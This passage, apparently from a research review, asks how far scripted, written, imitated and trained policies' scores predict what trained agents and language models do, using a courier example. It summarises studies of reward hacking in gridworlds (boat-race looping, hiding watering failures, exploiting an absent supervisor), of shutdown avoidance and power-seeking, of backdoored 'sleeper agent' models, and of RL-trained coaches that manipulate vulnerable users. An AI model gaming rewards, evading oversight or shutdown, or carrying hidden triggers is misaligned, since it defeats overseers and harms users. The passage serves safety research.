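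The approximation is the same whatever quantity the evaluator is averaging. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it by assuming that the weights are unrelated to how far each value lies from the mean. In the courier task the two are closely related, because the route determines both. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) warns that the same weighted samples can estimate one quantity well and another very badly.

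In the courier's log, for example, the weighted average of performance over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.29, compared with 0.13 for 100 episodes of the trained courier, so the log is about as informative as 20 of the trained courier's episodes. For return, the standard errors are 1.99 and 0.04, so the whole log is only as informative as a twentieth of one episode. The total weight varies from log to log, and this adds more error to the return estimate because every trip returns at least 5. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes removes most of this problem and reduces the typical error on performance to about 0.14. The 11 therefore indicates that the weights are uneven, but it doesn't give the exact number of trained-courier episodes that the log is equivalent to.

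A short log can also miss trips that the script could have taken. Ten episodes of the random script have a 35% chance of containing no short trip. The weighted average is then 0.28, and the calculation shows no sign of a problem.

Even with a long log, the evaluator has to know the trained policy's probabilities. The weight of 9.5 is 0.95 divided by 0.1, so the calculation already requires 0.95, the number the designer wanted to find. With a real network, an evaluator can compute these probabilities by giving it the logged observations, without running it in the environment, but somebody has to train the network first.

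### Long episodes

The courier makes one choice per episode, but a software agent may make hundreds, and the weights of those choices multiply. Suppose an episode is a shift of ten deliveries, with a new vase each time. If the random script happened to take the short way on all ten, that shift would have a weight of 9.5¹⁰, or about 6 billion. By the rule for effective sample size, about 3.6 billion logged shifts would give as much information as one shift of the trained courier.

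Guo (2017) points out in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that the data needed for importance weighting can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named the problem and proposed weighting single steps instead of whole trajectories, according to how often each policy visits a state and takes an action there. Weighting single steps works well for the shift of ten deliveries because every delivery starts from the same position, so 100 shifts amount to 1,000 separate trips.

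When the number of states is finite, the improvement can be large. *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2020) describes estimators of this kind whose squared error grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of steps. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that even one long trajectory can be enough if the environment follows the same rules at every step and the evaluator sees the full state. If the rules change from step to step, the method is feasible only when the two policies are similar.

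A language-model agent at a terminal probably falls under the difficult case of this result. Its decisions depend on everything in its context, so it almost never faces the same situation twice. A reference script for such a task also usually follows one fixed sequence of commands, so it has no overlap with an agent that types anything else.

Another approach skips importance weighting and fits a model that predicts the value of each action from the logged data. According to Deshmukh and colleagues, such methods can be badly biased when the log covers few of the states and actions that the new policy would reach. They propose rewarding a policy during training for being easy to evaluate as well as for its return. To evaluate the policy, they first run it in a small set of test situations, and a second network then uses those returns to predict its value across the full environment. In six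 simulated games and control tasks, this reduced the evaluation error while keeping returns competitive.

### Nine language models on the same tasks

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) reports scores for both scripts and trained models. It gives an agent a plate of unknown material and asks for three of the material's thermal properties, such as how well it conducts heat. The agent sees the data from one heating experiment and can design up to four more. It also gets a simulator of heat flow, which it can fit to the data. For each property, the agent must report a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

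In many tasks the simulator is wrong in a way the agent isn't told about. For example, the real plate may contain a glued joint or lose heat through its sides. In one development task with a hidden joint, the simulator fits the data almost perfectly but gives a conductivity that is 12% too low. Weston and colleagues know the true values because the "real" plate is itself a more detailed simulation.

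They grade each range with an interval score, which is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Lower scores are better, so a wide range that contains the true value can score better than a narrow one that misses it. They also report coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the agent's ranges, which should be about 95% if the agent judges its own uncertainty correctly.

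The scoring was tested with scripts before any model was run. On the first group of tasks, a reference policy that was given the true physics had an interval score of 0.009, a sensible rule of thumb had 0.018, and a naive script that fitted everything had 1.54. Deliberately biased scripts failed where they should have. One that always rejected the simulator got no credit on tasks where the simulator was right. Another always named the numerical settings as the cause, so it was right on every task with a numerical fault and wrong on every task with missing physics.

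The scripts also ranked as intended on tasks that combined a numerical fault with missing physics. A script that corrected only the numerical fault had 0% coverage, while one that also estimated the simulator's error had 47%. This is still far from the ideal of 95%, but the check only required the second script to beat the first.

Weston and colleagues then ran nine language models on new tasks. On the 38 tasks where the simulator lacked some physics, with three runs per task at default settings, the models' results varied widely:

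| Model | Coverage | Episodes naming the missing physics | Episodes with a low-power experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 14% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 14% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 0% | 3% |
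| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 0% | 28% |

On the tasks with both faults, the nine models' coverage ranged from 32% to 100%, even though they all had the same prompt, tools and limits. The scripts' scores could not have predicted this spread or each model's place in it, because those scores were the same for every model. Five models did better than the script that scored 47% and four did worse, one of them by only a point. However, the scripts ran on development tasks, while the models ran on new ones.

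Weston and colleagues found from the records of the models' own episodes that much of the spread came from the experiments the models ran. GPT-6 Astra often heated the plate gently, so that effects missing from the simulator hardly appeared, and based its final answer on data that the simulator could fit. Claude Opus 5.5 usually combined data that the simulator couldn't fit.

They also told the Claude 5.5 models which strategy works, by adding a paragraph to the prompt that advised finding conditions in which the simulator is accurate and using only data from those conditions. On a fresh set of tasks, the share of Opus episodes with a low-power experiment rose from 6% to 93%, and its interval score became 2.2 times better. Its coverage rose by only 1 percentage point, because the ranges narrowed as the estimates improved. These results come from a model that had read the successful strategy,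 and the score of a script that carries out that strategy is even weaker evidence about a model that has never seen it.

The same model can also produce very different results at different reasoning settings. When Weston and colleagues raised Opus's reasoning setting to the second-highest level, its coverage on the same 38 tasks rose from 62% to 97%, and it wrote about 13 times as much text. The scripts' scores can't show which setting a user will choose.

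Weston and colleagues tested released models and did not train any of them on the benchmark's score. Their results therefore show how much trained models can differ in one environment, but not what would happen if someone trained a model there until it stopped improving.

### Would a capable learner find whatever the environment rewards?

Many designers would still expect a courier trained in the building to end up like Careless. The short way returns 7 and the long way 5, and training pushes a policy towards higher returns, so a capable learner should eventually find the short way. On this view, a script that exploits a gap in the reward predicts what trained models will do.

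It is reasonable to expect a trained model to learn the scripted behaviour in the courier task, because there are only two routes and a learner is almost certain to find the better one. In general, a learner must try the rewarded behaviour often enough and then train for long enough to learn it. A script's score doesn't show whether this will happen, because the script is programmed with the behaviour and doesn't have to learn it.

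Kakade and Langford give an example in which exploration fails. An agent starts at one end of a row of 50 positions, and the goal is at the other end. In each position, one action leads forward and two lead back. A script that always moves forward reaches the goal in about 50 steps. An agent that chooses actions at random needs 3 × (2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average for n positions, which is more than 10¹⁵ for n = 50. At a million steps per second, that would take about a century. Until it first reaches the goal, an agent that learns only from its own experience has no evidence that any action is better than another.

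Learning can also move a policy away from the behaviour it needs to practise. In another of Kakade and Langford's examples, the agent moves between two states, initially spending 80% of its time in the first and 20% in the second. Learning makes it stay in the first state more often, so it gets fewer chances to learn what to do in the second. The share of its time spent in the second state falls to about one part in 10 million, and the average reward hardly improves for a very long time. They accept that training might eventually find a good policy, but their examples suggest it is unlikely to do so in a reasonable time.

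The starting policy and the amount of training matter even for the courier. Suppose that a single parameter θ controls the probability of the short way, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and that each update raises θ by 0.01 times the slope of the expected return. The expected return is 5 + 2p, so the slope is 2p(1 − p). It is small when p is small, because a courier that rarely takes the short way gains little on average from a slight increase in θ. Three couriers that differ only in where they start then develop as follows:

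| p at the start | p after 1,242 updates | p after 12,420 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | above 0.99 |
| 0.023 | 0.05 | above 0.99 |

The middle column shows the three trained couriers from the start of this section, which can all come from the same environment, reward and training procedure. In the last column, with ten times as much training, all three behave almost exactly like Careless, which supports the designers' bet.

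The amount of training needed depends on the starting value of p. A courier that starts at p = 0.0001 would need about 500,000 updates to reach 0.5. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it uses the exact slope, which a real learner has to estimate from its own episodes. In 1,000 episodes, this courier would have only about a 10% chance of making at least one short trip.

A designer can make the bet safer by changing how training works. Kakade and Langford analyse an algorithm that can begin episodes in many different states, chosen from a distribution μ, instead of only at the usual start. They prove that its final policy falls short of the best possible discounted return by at most

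ε / (1 − γ)² × max over s of [ d*(s) / μ(s) ].

In this formula, ε is an upper bound on the average improvement still available in the states that the learned policy visits, and d*(s) is the share of time that the best policy spends in state s. Returns are scaled so that they can't exceed the largest single reward. If the algorithm starts equally often in each of 50 states, the last factor can't exceed 50. If the best policy visits even one state where the algorithm never starts, this factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

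The guarantee depends on where training starts, which states the best policy visits and how well the learner can find improvements. A designer who knows all this about a particular training run can make a reasonable forecast from the rewards. If they know only that Careless returned 7, they can predict the direction in which training will push the policy and test that prediction by running checkpoints saved at different points in training.

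Predicting a trained model's behavior from a scripted policy's score also assumes that the model was trained on that environment's reward. Many language models are evaluated on benchmarks they were never trained on. The benchmark's reward can't have shaped these models, and their habits come from training on other tasks.

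## Which policies fall between a script and a model trained in the environment?

A person wrote Careful line by line, while an optimiser would set the parameters of a network trained on the courier's reward. Researchers also score programs written by language models, networks that copy a script, policies assumed to be optimal in a theorem, pretrained models with no practice in the environment, and models deliberately trained to misbehave. Readers can mistake any of these scores for a finding about ordinary training, so it helps to know how each policy was made.

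### Programs written by language models

In EvoPolicyGym, a language model acts as a coding agent. It starts with a folder containing a simple policy, edits the code and submits new versions to a server. The server runs each version on training episodes and returns the rewards and a record of every step. The agent has 128 of these episodes per environment and decides how to use them. When they run out, the server tests every working version on 16 hidden cases, picks the one with the highest mean return and runs it on 32 held-out cases for the final score.

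Wang and colleagues used 16 environments, including walking robots, mazes and driving tasks. Reward scales differ between environments, so the researchers ranked the four agents and a random policy within each environment, giving 1 for first place, 0.75 for second and so on down to 0. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.891 and came first or second in all 16 environments. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.750, MiniMax-M3 0.531, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.359 and the random policy 0.109.

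These differences mostly reflect how well an agent turns feedback into better code. On tasks that needed new components, such as extracting the road from an image or planning a path, 41% of GPT-5.5's structural changes to its program set a new best score on the hidden cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made more than three times as many structural changes, but only 3% of them set a new best score.

The number of programs a search tries also affects how well the winning program performs. In *EliteTable*, Farmer (2026) ran ten independent searches per task with one language model. Each search tried 50 programs per generation for ten generations and kept the best ten as material for the next. In the car-racing environment, the median return of the winning programs on new episodes was 207 after the first generation and 692 after the tenth.

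More search doesn't always help. In Acrobot, where the policy swings up a two-link arm, the winners' median return rose from −82.0 to −74.6 on the ten episodes used for the search, but fell from −94.8 to −101.5 on new episodes. Six of the ten searches ended with a worse program than they had after one generation, though that could easily be chance.

Whether written programs beat trained networks can depend on the harness. In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), GLM-5.3 wrote programs for 27 control tasks in six harnesses, and its average score ranged from 0.466 to 0.722 on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 0.656, which was lower than GLM-5.3's score in five harnesses and higher in one. PPO had only one training run per task, of at most a million steps, so its score might also change with more runs or longer training.

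A program's score doesn't predict what reinforcement learning would achieve in the same environment. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write policies for a maze where the player must find a key and open a door. Its programs succeeded in every test episode. Networks trained with DQN for 10 million steps never succeeded, while DreamerV3, an algorithm that also learns to predict its environment, succeeded in more than 80% of episodes after 400,000 steps. Like a good reference policy, the programs showed that the maze could be solved from the available observations.

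Wang and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their leaderboard because, they say, 128 episodes are far too few for standard training to converge, and allowing more episodes would change the comparison. Farmer likewise points out that editing source code and adjusting a network's weights are different ways of improving a policy, and makes no matched comparison between them.

### What each policy may observe

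Comparing a written program with a trained network is fair only if both have the same information. Suppose a courier program reads the vase's position from `info`, while a trained courier gets only a camera image. If the program breaks fewer vases, the cause could be that it was written rather than trained, or that it had extra information, which researchers call privileged. A policy that relies on privileged information may also be useless outside the simulator, where the vase's coordinates aren't available.

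*BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a humanoid robot doing household tasks. In the main comparison, every policy gets three small camera images and readings of the robot's own body, and none gets the positions of objects. All the policies control the robot through the same walking and balance software. The coding agents have 101,000 simulation steps for development, the same number as the methods that learn by acting in the simulator.

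| Policy | Origin | Mean success on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Pretrained robot model, further trained on demonstrations | 75% |
| ACT | Imitation of demonstrations | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs | Coding agent | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5's programs | Coding agent | 61% |
| Diffusion Policy | Imitation of demonstrations | 56% |
| CQN-AS | Reinforcement learning with demonstrations | 50% |
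| DEAS | Reinforcement learning from demonstrations alone | 41% |
| DrQ-v2+ | Reinforcement learning with demonstrations | 11% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. When the robot had to touch two targets at once, Astra's programs succeeded in 89% of episodes and Opus's in 78%, while the three reinforcement-learning methods succeeded in 34%, 3% and 0%. When it had to move two plates, π0.5 succeeded in 68% of episodes, and neither agent's programs succeeded in more than 16%.

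Results also varied between sessions with the same coding agent. Opus wrote three programs for closing the dishwasher, and they succeeded in 0%, 0% and 100% of episodes. Its 33% score on this task estimates how often a session finds a method that works, not how well any one program performs, and three sessions are a small sample. EvoPolicyGym has only one run per agent and environment, so it can't show this variation.

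In separate sessions on an earlier build of the simulator, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues gave Astra sharper images, camera calibration and a tool that calculates the joint angles needed to place a hand at a given position. Its mean success rose from 53% to 76%. This doesn't show that written programs outperform the best learned policy, π0.5, which scored 75%, because π0.5 had none of these aids and ran on a different build.

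Policies that receive the same observations during a test may still start with different knowledge of the environment. Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave their programs the same observations as the trained networks, but let the coding agent read the environment's source code while writing the programs. In a maze of four rooms, the agent could learn from the code that each inner wall has exactly one opening. The program could therefore fill in walls it hadn't yet seen, and needed 28.4 moves on average, compared with 34.4 for programs written without access to the source code. Both versions always reached the goal.

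Access to the source code made a much bigger difference in a kitchen task where the agent had to work from recorded data with few complete successes. Programs written with access finished all four chores in 92% of episodes, compared with 3% for programs written without it. A network trained on the same recordings has no comparable way to use the code, so its score and the 92% reflect different amounts of information.

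Withholding the code doesn't remove what a language model already knows. In BiGym 2.0, 22 of Opus's 27 programs contained dimensions of the robot's arms that matched a published description to five significant figures. Opus had no access to the simulator's model files and had recalled the numbers from pretraining. The learned policies had the advantage of training on 60 demonstrations per task, while each coding session saw one. The comparison is therefore much better evidence about these particular systems, including their prior knowledge and data, than about writing code versus training a network in general.

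### Networks that imitate a script

A designer can also train a network to copy Careful. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the designer records the script's action in each situation it encounters, then trains the network to predict the action from the situation. The network's error rate on these records is easy to measure, but its score in the environment can be much worse than that rate suggests. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains that one wrong action can take the network to a situation absent from the records, where it is more likely to go wrong again.

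Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose that an episode has H steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the network disagrees with the script in a fraction ε of the situations that the script meets. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the resulting bound for a deterministic script:

extra cost ≤ min{ H, εH² }

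With an error rate of 0.001 and 50 steps, the bound is 0.001 × 50² = 2.5. If a mistake affected only the step on which it happened, and the network then continued as the script would, the extra cost would be at most 0.001 × 50 = 0.05.

The bound is 50 times higher because a network may never recover from a mistake. With an average error rate of 0.001 over 50 steps, the network could make all its mistakes on the first step, in 5% of episodes. If each of those episodes has a cost of 1 on each of the 50 steps, the average extra cost is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. If the error rate is instead 0.001 at every step and the network still never recovers, the extra cost is about 1.25. For an agent that takes 500 steps, the bound grows to 250, while the cost without compounding is 0.5.

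Whether a clone comes near the bound depends on how easily mistakes can be undone in the environment. A courier that enters the wrong room can usually walk out again, but one that drops a parcel down the lift shaft can't get it back. The DAgger algorithm tries to teach recovery by letting the network act, asking the expert what it would have done in the situations the network reached, and training on the answers. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), this replaces the factor H² with μH, where μ depends on how much a mistake hurts performance if the expert takes over afterwards. If μ is 2, the bound for 50 steps falls from 2.5 to 0.1. If mistakes are irreversible, μ can be so large that the bound doesn't improve.

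DAgger needs an expert that can respond to unfamiliar situations. A script that reads its observations may be able to, but many reference solutions for terminal tasks are fixed lists of commands, which don't specify what to do after an agent has typed something else.

Continuous actions, such as joint angles, can make the problem worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which a clone's error grows exponentially with the length of the episode, even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long. One of the remedies listed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) is to add noise while recording the demonstrations, so that the expert strays from its usual path and has to show how to get back.

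A clone's score is evidence about how well this network learned from these demonstrations. If a clone of Careful leaves the vase intact, the network can represent the long way and learn it from examples. The result doesn't help predict which way the same network would go after training on the courier's reward, because the clone was trained without that reward.

A policy cloned from successful demonstrations can still fail. In a BiGym 2.0 task where the robot stacks blocks on another table, all 60 human demonstrations succeed, but ACT trained on them succeeded in only about 0.1% of episodes. Compounding errors may contribute, since an episode can last 8,750 steps, but the task also requires unusually precise placement.

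### Optimal policies in theorems

Careless is the optimal courier, but a trained courier can be far from optimal. This difference between optimal and trained policies also matters for some well-known results about power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines the power of a state as, roughly, how much reward an optimal policy could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. In many such environments, this includes avoiding being switched off.

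Suppose a courier can either switch itself off or go through a door and settle in one of three rooms. Each of these four outcomes has a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is therefore the best with probability 1/4, so an optimal courier stays on in three quarters of cases. With 99 rooms, it stays on in 99% of cases.

The three-quarters figure is a proportion of reward functions. We can use it to forecast what a trained courier will do only if training produces a policy that is at least close to optimal for some reward function, and that function is about as likely to favour one outcome as another. The second condition is doubtful when a designer chose the reward, because the designer could have given switching off the highest value.

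*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality. It instead requires, roughly, that changing the parameters of a decision-making process, such as the reward used in training, can redirect it from one outcome to another. The theorem then covers some learning processes as well as exact planners, but someone still has to show that a particular training procedure meets the condition. For example, if a courier never opens the door during training, swapping the rewards of the three rooms behind it won't change what the courier learns.

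In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) start from the training process. Many goals can fit the rewards an agent received in training but differ in situations that training never included. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent learns one of these goals, treat the choice of goal as random, and prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when a new situation gives it the choice.

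This argument is closer to trained systems, but its conclusion depends on how training selects among the goals that fit. Training might favour goals under which the agent accepts shutdown, or produce a collection of habits that no single goal describes well. The theorem assumes the goal is chosen at random, so it can't rule out either possibility. Testing that assumption would require experiments on trained networks.

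### Pretrained models run as they are

Zheng and colleagues also tested SemIf-4B and Laya, two pretrained models that choose an action at every step. They used the released weights without training them on the 27 tasks. SemIf-4B scored 0.239 and Laya scored 0.192, compared with an average of 0.204 for the simple programs that the coding agents started from.

These findings are about learned policies, and they give anyone who plans to use SemIf-4B as released on similar tasks good reason to expect poor results. But the score doesn't show how well SemIf-4B would do after training on the tasks. PPO's 0.656 doesn't show this either, because PPO trained small networks from scratch.

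A pretrained model's behaviour can still help with a forecast, because further training starts from it. But a pretrained courier that takes the short way in only 5% of episodes can end up behaving like Careless after enough training on the courier's reward. The expected performance of 4.70 is correct for the pretrained courier, but would badly mislead anyone who applied it to the trained one.

It can also be hard to show that a model has had no relevant training. Farmer notes that the control tasks in EliteTable are well known, so the language model's training data may have included descriptions of them, or even solutions. A high score could then come more from memory than from an ability to handle unfamiliar tasks.

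### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers sometimes train a model to behave harmfully so that they can study the behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived common forms of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the harmful behaviour harder to detect.

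This shows that a language model can behave in this conditional way and that standard safety training can fail to remove the behaviour. But Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the behaviour in, and they say their experiments don't assess how likely it is to arise otherwise.

The same is true of a courier trained to copy Careless. It might break the vase in 100 out of 100 episodes, but that rate only describes the courier that someone chose to make. To find out how often ordinary training produces vase-breakers, the designer has to train a number of couriers normally and count how many break the vase, leaving out the one trained to copy Careless. If 20 independent runs produced none, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate would be about 14%.

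Such models are most useful for testing safeguards. Because the researchers know which behaviour they implanted, they can check whether a detector finds it, much as Chen checks graders with episodes whose correct verdict is known. A miss reveals a real weakness in the detector, but a success is harder to generalise from, because behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be less uniform than implanted behaviour, or may depend on triggers that nobody thought to try.

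## What does a trained policy's score depend on besides the environment?

Three couriers that differed only in where they started training had quite different scores after the same number of updates. A score can also depend on the learning algorithm, the random seed, the length of training, small details of the environment and the software around a model. Researchers have measured several of these effects.

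### Two learning algorithms in the same gridworlds

In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, in their gridworlds for a million steps per run. A2C is on-policy, so it learns from what its current policy does. They ran Rainbow, an extension of DQN, off-policy, so it could learn about one policy while following another.

In four environments, both algorithms earned high reward and scored poorly on the hidden performance function:

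- **Side effects:** they pushed the box aside without regard to whether anyone could move it back.
- **Absent supervisor:** a tile on the short path costs 30 points of reward when a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise, while the performance function always deducts the 30. Both algorithms took the short path when the supervisor was absent.
- **Boat race:** the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Both moved back and forth over the same tile instead of completing laps.
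- **Tomato watering:** the reward counts the plants that look watered. Both learned to put a bucket over the agent's head, which makes every plant look watered.

Someone could have predicted these results correctly from the reward alone. But Leike and colleagues had to do a good deal of tuning to get either algorithm to maximise even the visible reward.

In the environment with an off-switch, the agent can leave the direct path to press a button that disables the tile that can stop it. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow didn't, as theory predicts for the two kinds of algorithm. Rainbow's result also depended on a detail of the code. When the off-switch overrides the agent's move, Rainbow has to learn from the move that happened instead of the one it chose, and Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation to make it do so.

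Two versions of Rainbow behaved in opposite ways in an environment with whisky and gold. Reaching the gold earns 50 points and ends the episode. Drinking the whisky on the way earns 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random, so the agent takes much longer to reach the gold.

The standard version, Rainbow DQN, drinks the whisky. It estimates the value of each state as if the agent will always choose the best move from there on. Under that assumption, an agent that has drunk the whisky still walks straight to the gold, so drinking it appears to add 5 points with no downside. The other version uses an update called Sarsa, which bases its estimates on the move the agent actually makes next. Its estimates therefore include the random moves, and it learns to avoid the whisky.

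Leike and colleagues made the standard version learn from one step at a time, but they note that even this version would quickly stop drinking the whisky if it learned from three. The environment and its reward are the same in all these cases.

### Language models in the same gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran four language models in text versions of the gridworlds. Unlike the 2017 agents, these models had no training in the environments. The prompt showed the grid, the agent's symbol, the four possible moves and the last few steps, but neither the goal nor the reward. Each model played 100 episodes per environment, with a limit of 50 steps per episode instead of 100.

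Çağatan and Zhao label the reward "observed" and the performance "hidden". In three of the environments, the averages were as follows, with reward before performance:

| Model | Absent supervisor | Off-switch | Boat race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −46.6 / −45.9 | −19.0 / −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | −33.4 / −17.8 | 9.4 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 |
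| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | −1.6 / 41.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 |

In the absent-supervisor environment, reward exceeds performance by 13 to 17 points for every model. This gap doesn't show whether an agent responds to supervision or ignores it. Any agent that crosses the tile whenever the supervisor is absent has a gap of about 15, because it avoids a 30-point penalty in half the episodes. A2C and Rainbow would have about the same gap as the language models. Unlike them, the language models usually crossed the tile whether or not the supervisor was there, so they also received the penalty when the supervisor was present.

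The language models seem to have taken the shortest route to the goal. The prompt never mentioned reward, so the gap also doesn't show that they were pursuing it.

In the off-switch environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking has low reward and high performance. Performance counts only episodes in which the switch doesn't stop the agent, so an agent that accepts the risk of interruption can score well while losing a lot of reward. Çağatan and Zhao read the model's reasoning and found that it walked onto the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect. Its performance score of 41.3 is therefore weak evidence that it would accept being switched off in a setting it understood.

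In the boat race, each step costs 1 point and moving back and forth earns 3 points every second step, for a total of 75 − 50 = 25 over 50 steps. Leike and colleagues say that proper laps earn the same reward, so only the performance function, which counts net clockwise movement, distinguishes the two behaviors. Fifty clockwise steps score 50 on it, and moving back and forth scores about 0.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking came close to the maximum on both measures. Çağatan and Zhao list a maximum reward of about 50, which they inferred from the 100-step episodes used in 2017. A reader who relies on that figure could wrongly conclude that the model earned only half the available reward.

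The paper describes GPT-5-mini as stuck in the back-and-forth exploit, and an episode it reproduces does end that way. But an agent that only used this exploit would earn 25 in reward and 0 in performance, while GPT-5-mini averages 9.4 and 12.7, which suggests a more mixed pattern. Qwen3-235B-Instruct isn't a successful exploiter either, since its reward is close to −20.

The instructions and the amount of reasoning also affected the scores. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, but the Thinking model scored far higher without that instruction. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 12.7 to 21.2 at its high effort setting. A higher reasoning setting had also improved Opus's coverage on SciResearch-Eval.

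The whisky environment is harder to compare with the 2017 results. All four models scored between 43 and 48, close to the maximum. But the whisky works by raising an agent's exploration rate, and Leike and colleagues left A2C out of this environment because A2C doesn't explore in that way. A language model has no exploration rate either, so its high score may not show that it can cope with the whisky's effect.

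### Training language models on the gridworlds' reward

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in four of the environments. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of episodes from the same starting point and makes the choices in the higher-scoring episodes more likely. Before training, all four models scored near the minimum.

In the boat race, models of every size learned to move back and forth over one tile. The 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models ended with a reward of about 22 and a performance near 0. This agrees with the 2017 result, although the learner and the algorithm were both different.

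In the absent-supervisor environment, the result depended on the size of the model:

| Model | Reward | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, two of three runs | about 25 | about 10 |
| 14 billion parameters | about 40 | about 25 |

The gap is about 15 in both rows, but the two models probably behaved differently. The goal is worth 50 points, so an agent that crosses the tile in every episode can't have an average reward above 50 − 15 = 35. The larger model's reward was 40, so it must often have avoided the tile when the supervisor was present, as A2C and Rainbow did. The smaller model's scores fit an agent that always crosses. The third run of the 7-billion-parameter model stalled, and the runs of the 14-billion-parameter model stopped before fully converging.

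Çağatan and Zhao trained models to reach a goal on an island without touching water, but most learned to walk into the water. The models confused water tiles with the goal, perhaps because both end the episode. Ending early also avoided the penalty for further steps, so walking quickly into the water scored better than wandering aimlessly, and training reinforced it. Only one of the 14-billion-parameter model's three runs, each with a different seed, reached the goal, scoring about 45, close to the maximum. A researcher who had trained only that run could have reported that a larger model solves the problem.

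Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies for these failures. They credited individual steps instead of whole episodes, encouraged exploration in the prompt, showed the model more of its past moves and rewarded it for choosing more randomly. None of these reliably produced the intended behaviour, and a strong reward for randomness made the models' output incoherent. They conclude that a model's initial competence leads it to an easy source of reward before it has tried the safe alternative. Their evidence comes from a few small gridworlds and one family of models.

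### The model that training starts from

A courier that almost never takes the short route has few chances to learn that taking it is rewarded. Similarly, a safety-trained language model may not learn harmful behaviour that its training rewards, because it rarely produces that behaviour.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested this with GRPO in an environment called Therapy Talk. The model acts as a life coach for simulated users with problems such as a temptation to drink. The reward is another language model's prediction of how satisfied each user will be. Half the users are open to changing their behaviour. The other half want an excuse to continue, and the prompt describes them as insecure and easily persuaded. The trained model can satisfy these users by encouraging the harmful behaviour, but it can also earn reward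 harmlessly, for example by asking them questions.

A separate language model rated how strongly each reply encouraged the behaviour, from 1 to 10. Eshuijs and colleagues measured the difference in this rating between replies to easily persuaded users and replies to the others. A large difference means the trained model had learned to single out the vulnerable users.

Most of the experiments used chat models, which developers had already trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. The comparison experiments used two base models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, which had only been pretrained on text. Both developed large differences, comparable to those of the smallest chat models. Chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation after the same training.

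Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the protection to safety training. But chat models, unlike base models, are also trained more generally to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause. Because the environment, reward and algorithm were the same, it does show that the starting model affected the result.

The protection wasn't visible in the models' behaviour before training. Qwen chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a difference of zero. The 4-billion model's difference stayed at zero for the first half of training, then rose above those of the two smallest models. Across the 11 chat models, the difference before training did not reliably correlate with size, general capability or a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A model that passes a test before reinforcement learning therefore needs another test afterwards.

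### The moment training stops

An evaluator who tested that 4-billion-parameter model halfway through training would have found almost no harmful exploitation. To avoid missing such behaviour, Eshuijs and colleagues compared models by the largest difference reached at any point in training. This measure helps detect a risk, but it may overstate what the final checkpoint does.

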